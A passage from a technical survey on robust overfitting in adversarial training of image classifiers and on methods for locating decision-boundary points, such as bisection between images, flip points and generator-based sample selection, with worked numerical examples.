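| 1 | 6.4 | 0.25 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.99 | almost 0% |

When a model is trained on a single sample, that sample is about 26 times farther from the decision boundary than a new one. The weights contain the sample's noise, which increases its margin but makes new samples easier to attack.

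The noise in each weight has size σ/√n, so an attack of size ε stops working reliably once n is of order ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like d^(1/4), the largest noise at which one sample still gives low ordinary error. The averaging learner then needs on the order of ε²√d samples to be robust. They also prove that every learning algorithm needs this many, up to a logarithmic factor.

The example correctly predicts that more data improves robustness, as both semi-supervised training and generated images do. It doesn't predict robust overfitting, which happens while the number of samples stays the same. Too little data can explain a large gap at the end of training, but not why the network was more robust 100 epochs earlier.

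### Overfitted networks that remain robust

A perfect robust fit does not always rule out robust generalisation. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, construct infinitely many networks that minimise the adversarial training loss, even with some wrong labels, and still have a small robust test error. They assume that:

- the two classes are at least 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm
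- the best possible classifier is never close to undecided, so the true probability of a class always differs from ½ by more than some ζ
- this probability is a smooth function of the input
- the data are spread fairly evenly, without extreme concentrations
- the training samples are more than 6ε apart.

The constructed network follows the best possible classifier everywhere except in small regions around the training samples, where it fits their labels. In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball of radius ε is a cube with sides 2ε, so the cubes around n samples have a total volume n(2ε)^d. A new input inside a cube with the wrong label is misclassified without an attack. An attacker can also move any input within 2ε of a mislabelled sample into its cube, which raises the volume to n(4ε)^d. Up to constants, the first volume bounds the additional ordinary error and the second bounds the additional robust error.

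In two dimensions, with 100 samples and a radius of 0.01, the volumes are 4% and 16% of the unit square. Robust error can therefore be much higher than ordinary error, even in a good solution. Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the additional robust error for every minimiser of this size, although the bound is zero if no labels are wrong.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, n(4ε)^d is about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁴, so memorised cubes would be harmless if images were spread evenly over all pixel values. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, so the calculation gives no useful estimate for them. Still, it agrees with the random-label experiments, which suggest that memorised cubes are too far from most test images to affect them directly.

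The condition on network size is more restrictive than it looks. The construction needs about n + ζ^(−d/α) parameters, ignoring logarithms, where α is the number of derivatives, a measure of smoothness. With d = 3,072 and ζ = 0.1, it would need 10¹⁵³⁶ parameters for two derivatives, while for 3,072 derivatives the second term would be only 10. The number of parameters is close to the number of samples only in the second case. The result doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound because it assumes smoothness, whereas the lower bound uses a grid with arbitrary labels.

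Shi and colleagues design the networks using the true data distribution, which a training algorithm doesn't know. They have a related result for regression that needs only the training data, but they note that it shows only that such solutions exist, not how an optimisation algorithm could find them. The theorem is consistent with the observation that noisy labels and larger radii make overfitting worse, but not with the improvement Wang, Li and colleagues found at radii above about 10/255.

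### Clean generalisation with robust memorisation

A network can fit the perturbation balls around its training samples and still generalise badly under attack. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) starts from the observation that adversarially trained networks often classify over 80% of unperturbed test images correctly, but only about 50% under attack.

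Suppose a classifier is accurate on unperturbed data but easy to attack. Adding a correction for each training sample that enforces the correct label throughout the sample's perturbation ball reduces the robust training error to zero. Each correction has to store the centre of a ball, which takes d numbers, so the corrections for n training samples need of order n · d parameters in total. On new inputs outside the balls, the network is as accurate as before and almost as easy to attack.

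This network and the ones that Shi and colleagues construct all minimise the robust training loss, so the loss can't determine which of them training will produce. To find that out, we have to study the training process.

Li and Li analysed adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of patches, some containing a signal and others only noise. The network first learns some of the signal. Because the attack weakens the signal, the network then reduces the remaining loss by gradually memorising the random noise in individual samples. Lee and Chung later used a similar model, but traced the memorisation to a few samples whose signal the network cannot represent.

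This account explains why ordinary accuracy stays high while robust training accuracy keeps rising. It also fits the finding that the final network still classifies most of the forgotten test images correctly without an attack. Fu and Wang (*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, 2023) object that the account covers only shallow networks and doesn't explain why a network loses robustness it already had.

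### Training dynamics in the kernel regime

Fu and Wang extend the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to adversarial training and derive a formula for the network's output at any time. They conclude that a wide network trained adversarially for a long time ends up at the same solution as ordinary training.

The derivation is easiest for a network with one output. Let u be the vector of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the unperturbed training samples, under squared loss. Instead of searching a fixed ball, the attack on sample i follows the gradient of the loss for a time S at a rate ηᵢ. In the linearised network, the slope of the output with respect to the input keeps its initial value. If κᵢ is the squared length of that slope, the error e during the attack satisfies

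de/ds = κᵢ · ηᵢ · e.

The attack therefore multiplies the error by gᵢ = exp(κᵢηᵢS), which is at least 1. If κᵢηᵢS = 1, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.27. Training on the enlarged errors gives

du/dt = −K G u,

where K is the kernel matrix of the training samples and G is a diagonal matrix of the factors gᵢ. Ordinary training is the case where every factor is 1.

For a new input x, let k(x) be the vector of its kernel values with the training samples. Its output changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀGu. The equation for u implies that Gu = −K⁻¹ du/dt, so we can integrate over time and get

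f_t(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ ( u(0) − u(t) ).

If the attack strength is constant, u(t) = exp(−KGt) u(0), and substituting this gives the closed form

f_t(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ ( I − exp(−KGt) ) u(0).

For an attack whose strength changes over time, Fu and Wang replace Gt with the integral of G. Their proof combines matrix exponentials from successive time intervals, which is valid only if the matrices commute. They do commute when the attack strength is constant.

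The conclusion about long training holds in the linearised model even without this step. Consider the quantity V = uᵀK⁻¹u. It changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2uᵀGu ≤ −2‖u‖² ≤ −2λV,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, assumed positive. V therefore shrinks to zero at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and so the errors u(t) vanish too. The attack enters the formula for f_t(x) only through u(t). In the limit,

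f(x) = f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u(0),

which is exactly the limit of ordinary training.

Suppose there are two unrelated samples, for which K is the identity matrix, and the attack multiplies one error by 4 and leaves the other unchanged. At t = 0.5, the network has removed 86% of the first error and 39% of the second, while ordinary training would have removed 39% of both. By t = 10, either kind of training has removed more than 99.99% of both errors. The attack changes the order in which the network fits the samples but not the final result, so stopping early preserves the difference in how well they are fitted.

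### Does the kernel result explain robust overfitting?

The kernel model's return to the ordinary solution depends partly on how Fu and Wang simplify the attack. Under squared loss, the gradient shrinks to zero with the error, so the simulated attack weakens. PGD takes steps of a fixed size as long as the gradient isn't exactly zero, so it can still move an image to the edge of the ball after the network has fitted that image. The linearised model also updates the weights using gradients at the unperturbed samples, so the network never has to fit the other points in the ball.

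Fu and Wang prove that a wide network stays close to its linearised version during training, but their proof keeps the training time fixed as the width grows. The result about unlimited training therefore applies to the linearised model, and a network of finite width might behave differently.

The paper's experiments used networks trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images. The paper also proposes Adv-NTK, which directly optimises the diagonal matrix in the closed form for an infinitely wide network, using PGD attacks on held-out images. The table gives some of the test accuracies under PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

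| Architecture | Adversarial training, finite width | Ordinary training, infinite width | Adv-NTK, infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 3 layers | 26.93 | 2.81 | 23.45 |
| Dense, 5 layers | 21.05 | 4.74 | 21.90 |
| Dense, 10 layers | 10.00 | 10.04 | 20.21 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62 | 1.31 | 26.79 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00 | 3.50 | 13.13 |

An accuracy of 10.00% is no better than guessing, so adversarial training failed for the deepest networks. Adv-NTK shows that the formula includes fairly robust solutions. But it finds them by optimising robustness directly, so the results don't show that adversarial training reaches these solutions or later moves away from them. Adv-NTK also did not beat the best checkpoint of adversarial training.

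The kernel theory predicts that robustness first rises and then falls, and that early stopping helps, but its predicted endpoint doesn't match practical networks. If adversarial training ended at the solution ordinary training reaches, the network would lose robustness on the training images too, as it does in catastrophic overfitting. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, robustness on the training images increased, and the final CIFAR-10 network still classified 48.6% of test images correctly under attack.

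The kernel model also has trouble explaining the effect of the learning rate. In the model, a lower learning rate only makes the network move more slowly along the same path, so lowering it should delay the decline. On CIFAR-10, however, the decline usually starts when the learning rate drops.

### Algorithmic stability

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much the trained network depends on any single training sample. If replacing any one sample hardly changes the weights, the network cannot have memorised much about that sample, and the network's training and test losses must be close.

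Suppose two training runs have the same initial weights and the same order of samples, except that one of the n samples differs. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss and a small learning rate, a step on a shared sample does not move the two sets of weights further apart. In adversarial training, such a step can move them further apart because of the gradient jumps that Dong, Xu and colleagues blame for the failure of PGD training on random labels. These jumps are at most 2εK′ in size, where K′ limits how fast the gradient changes as the input moves.

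With learning rate α, a step on a shared sample can therefore add 2αεK′ to the distance between the weights. A step on the sample that differs can add 2αL, where L now bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, but this happens only once in n steps on average. After T steps, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most

L · ( 2εK′ + 2L/n ) · αT.

If the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates replaces αT. The 1/n term is the usual bound for ordinary training and shrinks as the dataset grows. The ε term does not shrink with more data, which could explain why adversarial training has a much larger generalisation gap than ordinary training on the same dataset. The bound also grows with training time.

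The upper bound fits the timing of robust overfitting poorly, however. In the CIFAR-10 schedule of Rice and colleagues, about 95% of the sum of the learning rates had accumulated before the first learning-rate drop, but the robust test error rose after it. The bound may be correct but too loose to show when the gap opens. It also assumes a convex loss, which is unrealistic for deep networks, although Xiao and colleagues have weaker results without this assumption.

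### A training distribution that gets harder

The perturbed images also change during training. *On robust overfitting* (2023) treats the perturbed images at each point in training as a separate data distribution. The later in adversarial training the images are generated, the less well a new network trained on them generalises to similarly perturbed test images. This growing difficulty in generalising accompanies robust overfitting.

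The idea fits the experiment by Dong, Liu and Shang, in which a second network overfitted even though its perturbed training images stayed fixed. It also explains the role of training time, which bounds based only on capacity or sample size cannot. But the correlation doesn't show whether memorisation makes the perturbations harder to learn from or harder perturbations cause memorisation. One could test this by training a new network on perturbations generated by another network whose training was stopped early, and checking whether the new network's robust test error still rises.

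## Finding boundary points when the training set contains almost none

The most direct way to study a decision boundary is to look at inputs that lie on it. Once a network has converged, very few of its training samples lie on the boundary, so researchers construct boundary points or look for them outside the training set.

Researchers need boundary points to map where one of a network's classes ends and the next begins. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, compare the image with a neutral baseline, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats locating the boundary as essential for producing that baseline. Other researchers measure how complicated a boundary is, or look for new training data in regions where a network is undecided.

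### Why nearly tied training samples run out

The simplest method is to pick the training samples whose two highest class probabilities differ by at most, say, 0.1. The correct class then has a probability of at most 0.55, so each of these samples has a loss of at least 0.60. In one CIFAR-10 run, Soudry and colleagues measured an average training loss of 0.002 at epoch 400 and 0.00003 at epoch 4,000. With 50,000 training images, the first loss allows at most 167 such samples and the second at most two.

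Hengshuai Yao encountered this problem in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*. The paper's VGG19, which has 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, gives almost every training cat and dog a probability close to 1 for its own class. None of them is ambiguous, so no training samples meet the usual definition of the boundary as the set of points where the two classes tie.

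The final network also separates cats from dogs in the training set too cleanly to explain its mistakes on new images. It classifies only about 87% of test cats correctly, compared with about 96% for its best class. Yao therefore goes back to checkpoints from shortly before the end of training. At a training accuracy of 99.48%, many dogs still lie among the cats and vice versa. At 99.87%, more images lie near the boundary between cats and dogs than near the boundary between cats and any other class, which matches the errors on the test set.

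These checkpoints show which classes the network found hard to separate, but training has since moved the boundary past the samples that used to lie near it, so they are no longer boundary points. There are also few of them. An accuracy of 99.87% on 50,000 images leaves 65 errors, although some correctly classified images will also be close to a tie between classes.

### Bisecting between two images

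A network that has fitted its training set still has a boundary between any two samples of different classes. *DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to draw two-dimensional maps of a classifier at successive stages of training. It constructs new boundary points for each checkpoint, so it does not have to rely on ambiguous training samples.

They first widen the boundary into a thin band. For each input, they rescale the logits so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The input lies on the δ-boundary if the two highest rescaled logits differ by at most δ, or equivalently if

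(highest logit − second-highest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit) ≤ δ.

Multiplying all the logits by ten does not change this ratio, so the band stays where it is when the network merely becomes more confident. But the band can include inputs whose top two classes have very different probabilities. If the logits range from −5 to 15 and δ is 0.1, the top two can differ by 2, which makes the winning class e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the runner-up. The definition also needs at least three classes, because with two classes the rescaled logits are always 1 and 0.

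To find a point in this band, Yang and colleagues take two images that the network assigns to different classes and blend them pixel by pixel:

blend = λ · first image + (1 − λ) · second image.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the prediction has to change somewhere. Bisection finds such a place by classifying the midpoint and keeping the half whose two ends still have different predictions. The number of halvings is about

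log₂( length of the segment / width of the band on the segment ).

For a segment of length 20 and a band of width 0.1, the number of halvings needed is log₂ 200, or about 7.6, so eight are enough. They leave an interval of length 20/256, or about 0.08. Each halving takes one prediction and no gradients. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds only one of the crossings.

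Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and generated one boundary point for every ten training samples, or 5,000 for CIFAR-10. They also capped λ at 0.4 so that each blend stays recognisably closer to one of the images. The cap excludes crossings near the middle of a segment and probably causes some searches to fail.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, and a random search could easily return far more points for some pairs than for others. Yang and colleagues therefore choose the next pair according to

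0.8 · (the pair's share of the total shortage) + 0.2 · (the pair's success rate so far).

A pair's shortage is the number of points by which it falls below the average. If three pairs have 10, 20 and 60 points, the average is 30 and the shortages are 20, 10 and 0. With success rates of 50%, 90% and 90%, the formula gives 0.63, 0.45 and 0.18, which become probabilities of about 50%, 35% and 14% when scaled to add up to 1. Even the pair with the most points keeps some chance of selection, because more points are easy to find for that pair.

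The resulting maps can also show memorisation. When Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the mislabelled images stayed in the region of their original class for much of training, and some moved to the region of the wrong label only in late epochs.

### Do these points lie near the data?

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, also search the segments between training samples for boundary points, to measure how complicated a boundary is. They gather neighbouring boundary points, compute the share of the points' variance along each of several perpendicular directions, and take the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Points along a straight line score 0, and points that vary equally in every direction score 1. Three convolutional networks trained to tell cats from dogs had average scores of 0.850,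 0.877 and 0.887, and test accuracies of 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%. The most accurate network had the simplest boundary, but three networks with different architectures are weak evidence of a relationship.

Guan and Loew argue that only the part of the boundary close to the data matters, and that segments between samples are a good way to reach it. The second claim is doubtful, because if a segment of length 20 crosses the boundary at its midpoint, the crossing is 10 away from both images, while the nearest boundary point may be much closer in another direction. The crossing points don't look much like real data either, since Guan and Loew describe theirs as resembling mixed photographs of cats and dogs.

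In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that the decision boundaries of CIFAR-10 networks curve less between two test images than close to a single image. A complexity score based on segments may therefore make a boundary look simpler than it is near the samples.

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, try to find more realistic boundary points. Their method, DeepDIG, trains an autoencoder (a network that reproduces its input) to alter images of one class slightly, so that the classifier assigns them to a second class. Another autoencoder alters the results so that the classifier assigns them to the first class again. DeepDIG then bisects between the two similar images, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary, until the two class probabilities differ by less than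 0.0001. The search fails if a midpoint falls into a third class. DeepDIG also takes a lot of training to set up, since each direction between two classes needs its own two autoencoders. Ten classes have 90 such directions and would need 180 autoencoders.

### The nearest boundary points

For questions about robustness, the most useful boundary point is the one nearest to a given input. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, call any point on the boundary a flip point. For an input x with predicted class i and a rival class j, they look for the closest flip point x̂ by solving

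minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z(i) = z(j) and z(i) > z(k) for every other class k,

where z denotes the network's outputs at x̂. The last condition rules out points where i and j tie for, say, fifth place, because the prediction does not change there.

The problem is not convex, so a solver may miss the closest boundary point. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared several solvers, which almost always reached the same point. For fewer than 5% of the images, some solvers found a closer point than others. The solvers' agreement is some evidence that they found the closest point, but they all started from the image itself and could have missed the same distant solution.

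Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed each flip point for an image in less than a second on a 2017 laptop. At that speed, finding one flip point for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take up to 14 hours, and finding one for each of the nine other classes for every image would take up to five days. They used small networks and compressed each image into at most 2,304 numbers, so larger networks would probably take longer.

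Attacks with a fixed radius reach the same region of input space but often overshoot the boundary. They maximise the loss within the radius, which usually takes most of the permitted distance. For one picture of a ship, an attack with a radius of 0.5 ended 0.494 away from the original, well past the point where the line between the two images crossed the boundary. The closest flip point was only 0.178 away from the original.

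Bisection corrects much of this error. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) uses PGD to find inputs on the other side of the boundary, then bisects to get as close to the boundary as required. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested a combination that needs even less computation. It draws a straight line from the original image in the direction of the gradient there, then searches along the line for a tie between classes. On average, the points it found were only 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip points. For 7% of the images, however, the line left the range of valid pixel values before it reached the boundary.

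*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that a one-step attack becomes much less effective far from the training data because the gradients almost vanish there. Starting the search for boundary points from training samples therefore helps, even if none of them is ambiguous.

### Choosing new training data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest adding flip points to the training set. When a correctly classified image has a flip point nearby, adding that point with the image's label tends to push the boundary away from the image. Adversarial training does something similar at every step. They also added a correctly labelled flip point for each training image that an MNIST network had misclassified, and test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%.

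Distance to the boundary can also identify the most useful samples in an existing dataset. A network trained on the 9,463 MNIST images closest to their flip points reached 97.9% test accuracy. Random subsets of the same size gave 96.2% on average, and the images farthest from their flip points gave 90.6%. The network used to compute the distances had perfectly fitted the half of MNIST it was trained on, so a sample can be informative about the boundary even after the network has learned to classify it correctly.

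*BOOD* (2025) ranks samples in feature space by the number of attack steps needed to change their class. It then pushes the features with the lowest counts across the boundary and generates images from them to help a network recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. Counting steps is quick, but two samples with the same count can lie at different distances from the boundary.

Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, don't construct boundary points at all. They let a generator propose candidate images and select the most useful ones. If Δ is the difference between a candidate's two highest probabilities, its importance is

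r = exp( −Δ² / (2τ²) ) · (entropy of the probabilities) · (similarity to real data).

The constant τ determines how close to a tie a candidate has to be to score highly. With τ = 0.2, the first factor is 0.88 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.01 for a difference of 0.6. The final score is also lower in regions that already contain many real samples. LiBaGS therefore favours plausible images near the boundary where real data are sparse, and it stops adding images when the expected benefit becomes small.

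The gains on photographs were slight. Moturu and colleagues trained a classifier for cats and dogs on 25 real CIFAR-10 images per class, adding images chosen from 50 candidates per class generated by a diffusion model. Accuracy was 80.40% without generated images, 81.20% with randomly chosen ones and 81.59% with those chosen by LiBaGS. Results varied by more than 1.5 percentage points between runs, so the advantage over random selection could easily be chance. Choosing the most uncertain candidates gave 80.84%, which suggests that being near the decision boundary is not enough to make an image useful.

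The selection compares every candidate with every other. For 100 candidates this is trivial, but for 100,000 the table of similarities would have 10 billion entries and take up about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

The methods reach different parts of the boundary, and their costs differ widely.

| Method | Where it looks | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | Around the samples the network fitted last | One pass through the training set per checkpoint | Shows an earlier boundary |
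| Bisection between images | Between the classes | About eight predictions per point | Blended images, less curved parts of the boundary |
| DeepDIG | Between the classes, close to altered real images | Two autoencoders per direction between classes, then bisection | Limited to what the autoencoders produce |
| Closest flip points | Nearest to each starting image | One optimisation problem per point | Favours the directions in which the network is most vulnerable |
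| Attack and bisection | Near each starting image | Several gradient steps, then a few predictions | Depends on the attack, may miss nearer points |
| LiBaGS | Among realistic generated images | Image generation, then all pairwise comparisons | Inherits the generator's flaws, and candidates may not be very close to the boundary |

### Rare in the training set but easy to reach

The shortage may hardly matter, because the DeepFool estimates showed that distances to the boundary in input space are small in an ordinary network. A boundary point should therefore be only a few gradient steps from almost any training sample.

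The flip-point experiments support this objection. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network on 30 measurements of breast tumours, most of them on a scale from 0 to 1, until it classified every training case correctly. Its top probability averaged above 99%, yet the training cases were on average only 0.106 from the boundary, about the same as correctly classified new cases (0.103). Choosing samples by their probabilities would have returned almost none, although many were close to the boundary.

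Probabilities can also be misleading about which samples are closest to the boundary. An MNIST network classified a handwritten 8 as a 3 with a probability of 98%, but the image was only 0.16 from the boundary between the two classes. Conversely, *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) found that transformers were less confident about ImageNet pictures than convolutional networks were, even though the transformers' boundaries were farther away along the direction of a one-step attack.

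Each image also has many boundary points nearby. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and looked for the shortest path from each to the boundary, then for the shortest path perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary increased slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In random directions between these 50, the boundary was usually not much farther away, although they could measure this only where the altered image stayed within the valid pixel range.

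So for an ordinary network the objection is correct if any boundary point will do. It is less convincing if the goal is to map the classes, because a point reached by a tiny perturbation looks almost exactly like the original image. Thousands of such points would show how the boundary runs near the training samples, but little about the space between a typical cat and a typical dog. Mickisch and colleagues likewise caution that their finding of shrinking distances does not rule out that the boundary moves away from the training data in some directions.

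### Searching around robustly fitted samples

Adversarial training makes nearby boundary points much harder to find around training samples. In the TRADES network that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels, PGD at 8/255 turns a correct prediction into a wrong one for only about 40 of the 50,000 training images, but for about 4,000 of the 10,000 test images. New images are therefore a far better starting point when searching for boundary points of such a network.

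A larger radius reaches the boundary from more training samples, but makes the changes easier to see. In the networks Paiton and colleagues compared, perturbations were visible from about the 20th direction after adversarial training, but only beyond the 50th after ordinary training. Some of the boundary points may no longer show the original object clearly.

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, near individual images and between them. Methods that follow a linear approximation, such as DeepFool, should therefore predict the boundary's position more accurately, even though it is farther away. In most cases, the 50 nearest directions included more of the other classes, so a single image could supply boundary points for more pairs of classes.

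Bisection between images is almost unaffected. If the largest pixel difference between two images is 0.8, a ball of radius 8/255 covers only about 4% of the segment at each end. Even if the network fits both balls perfectly, its prediction must change somewhere in the remaining 92%, and eight halvings can find that change as easily as before.
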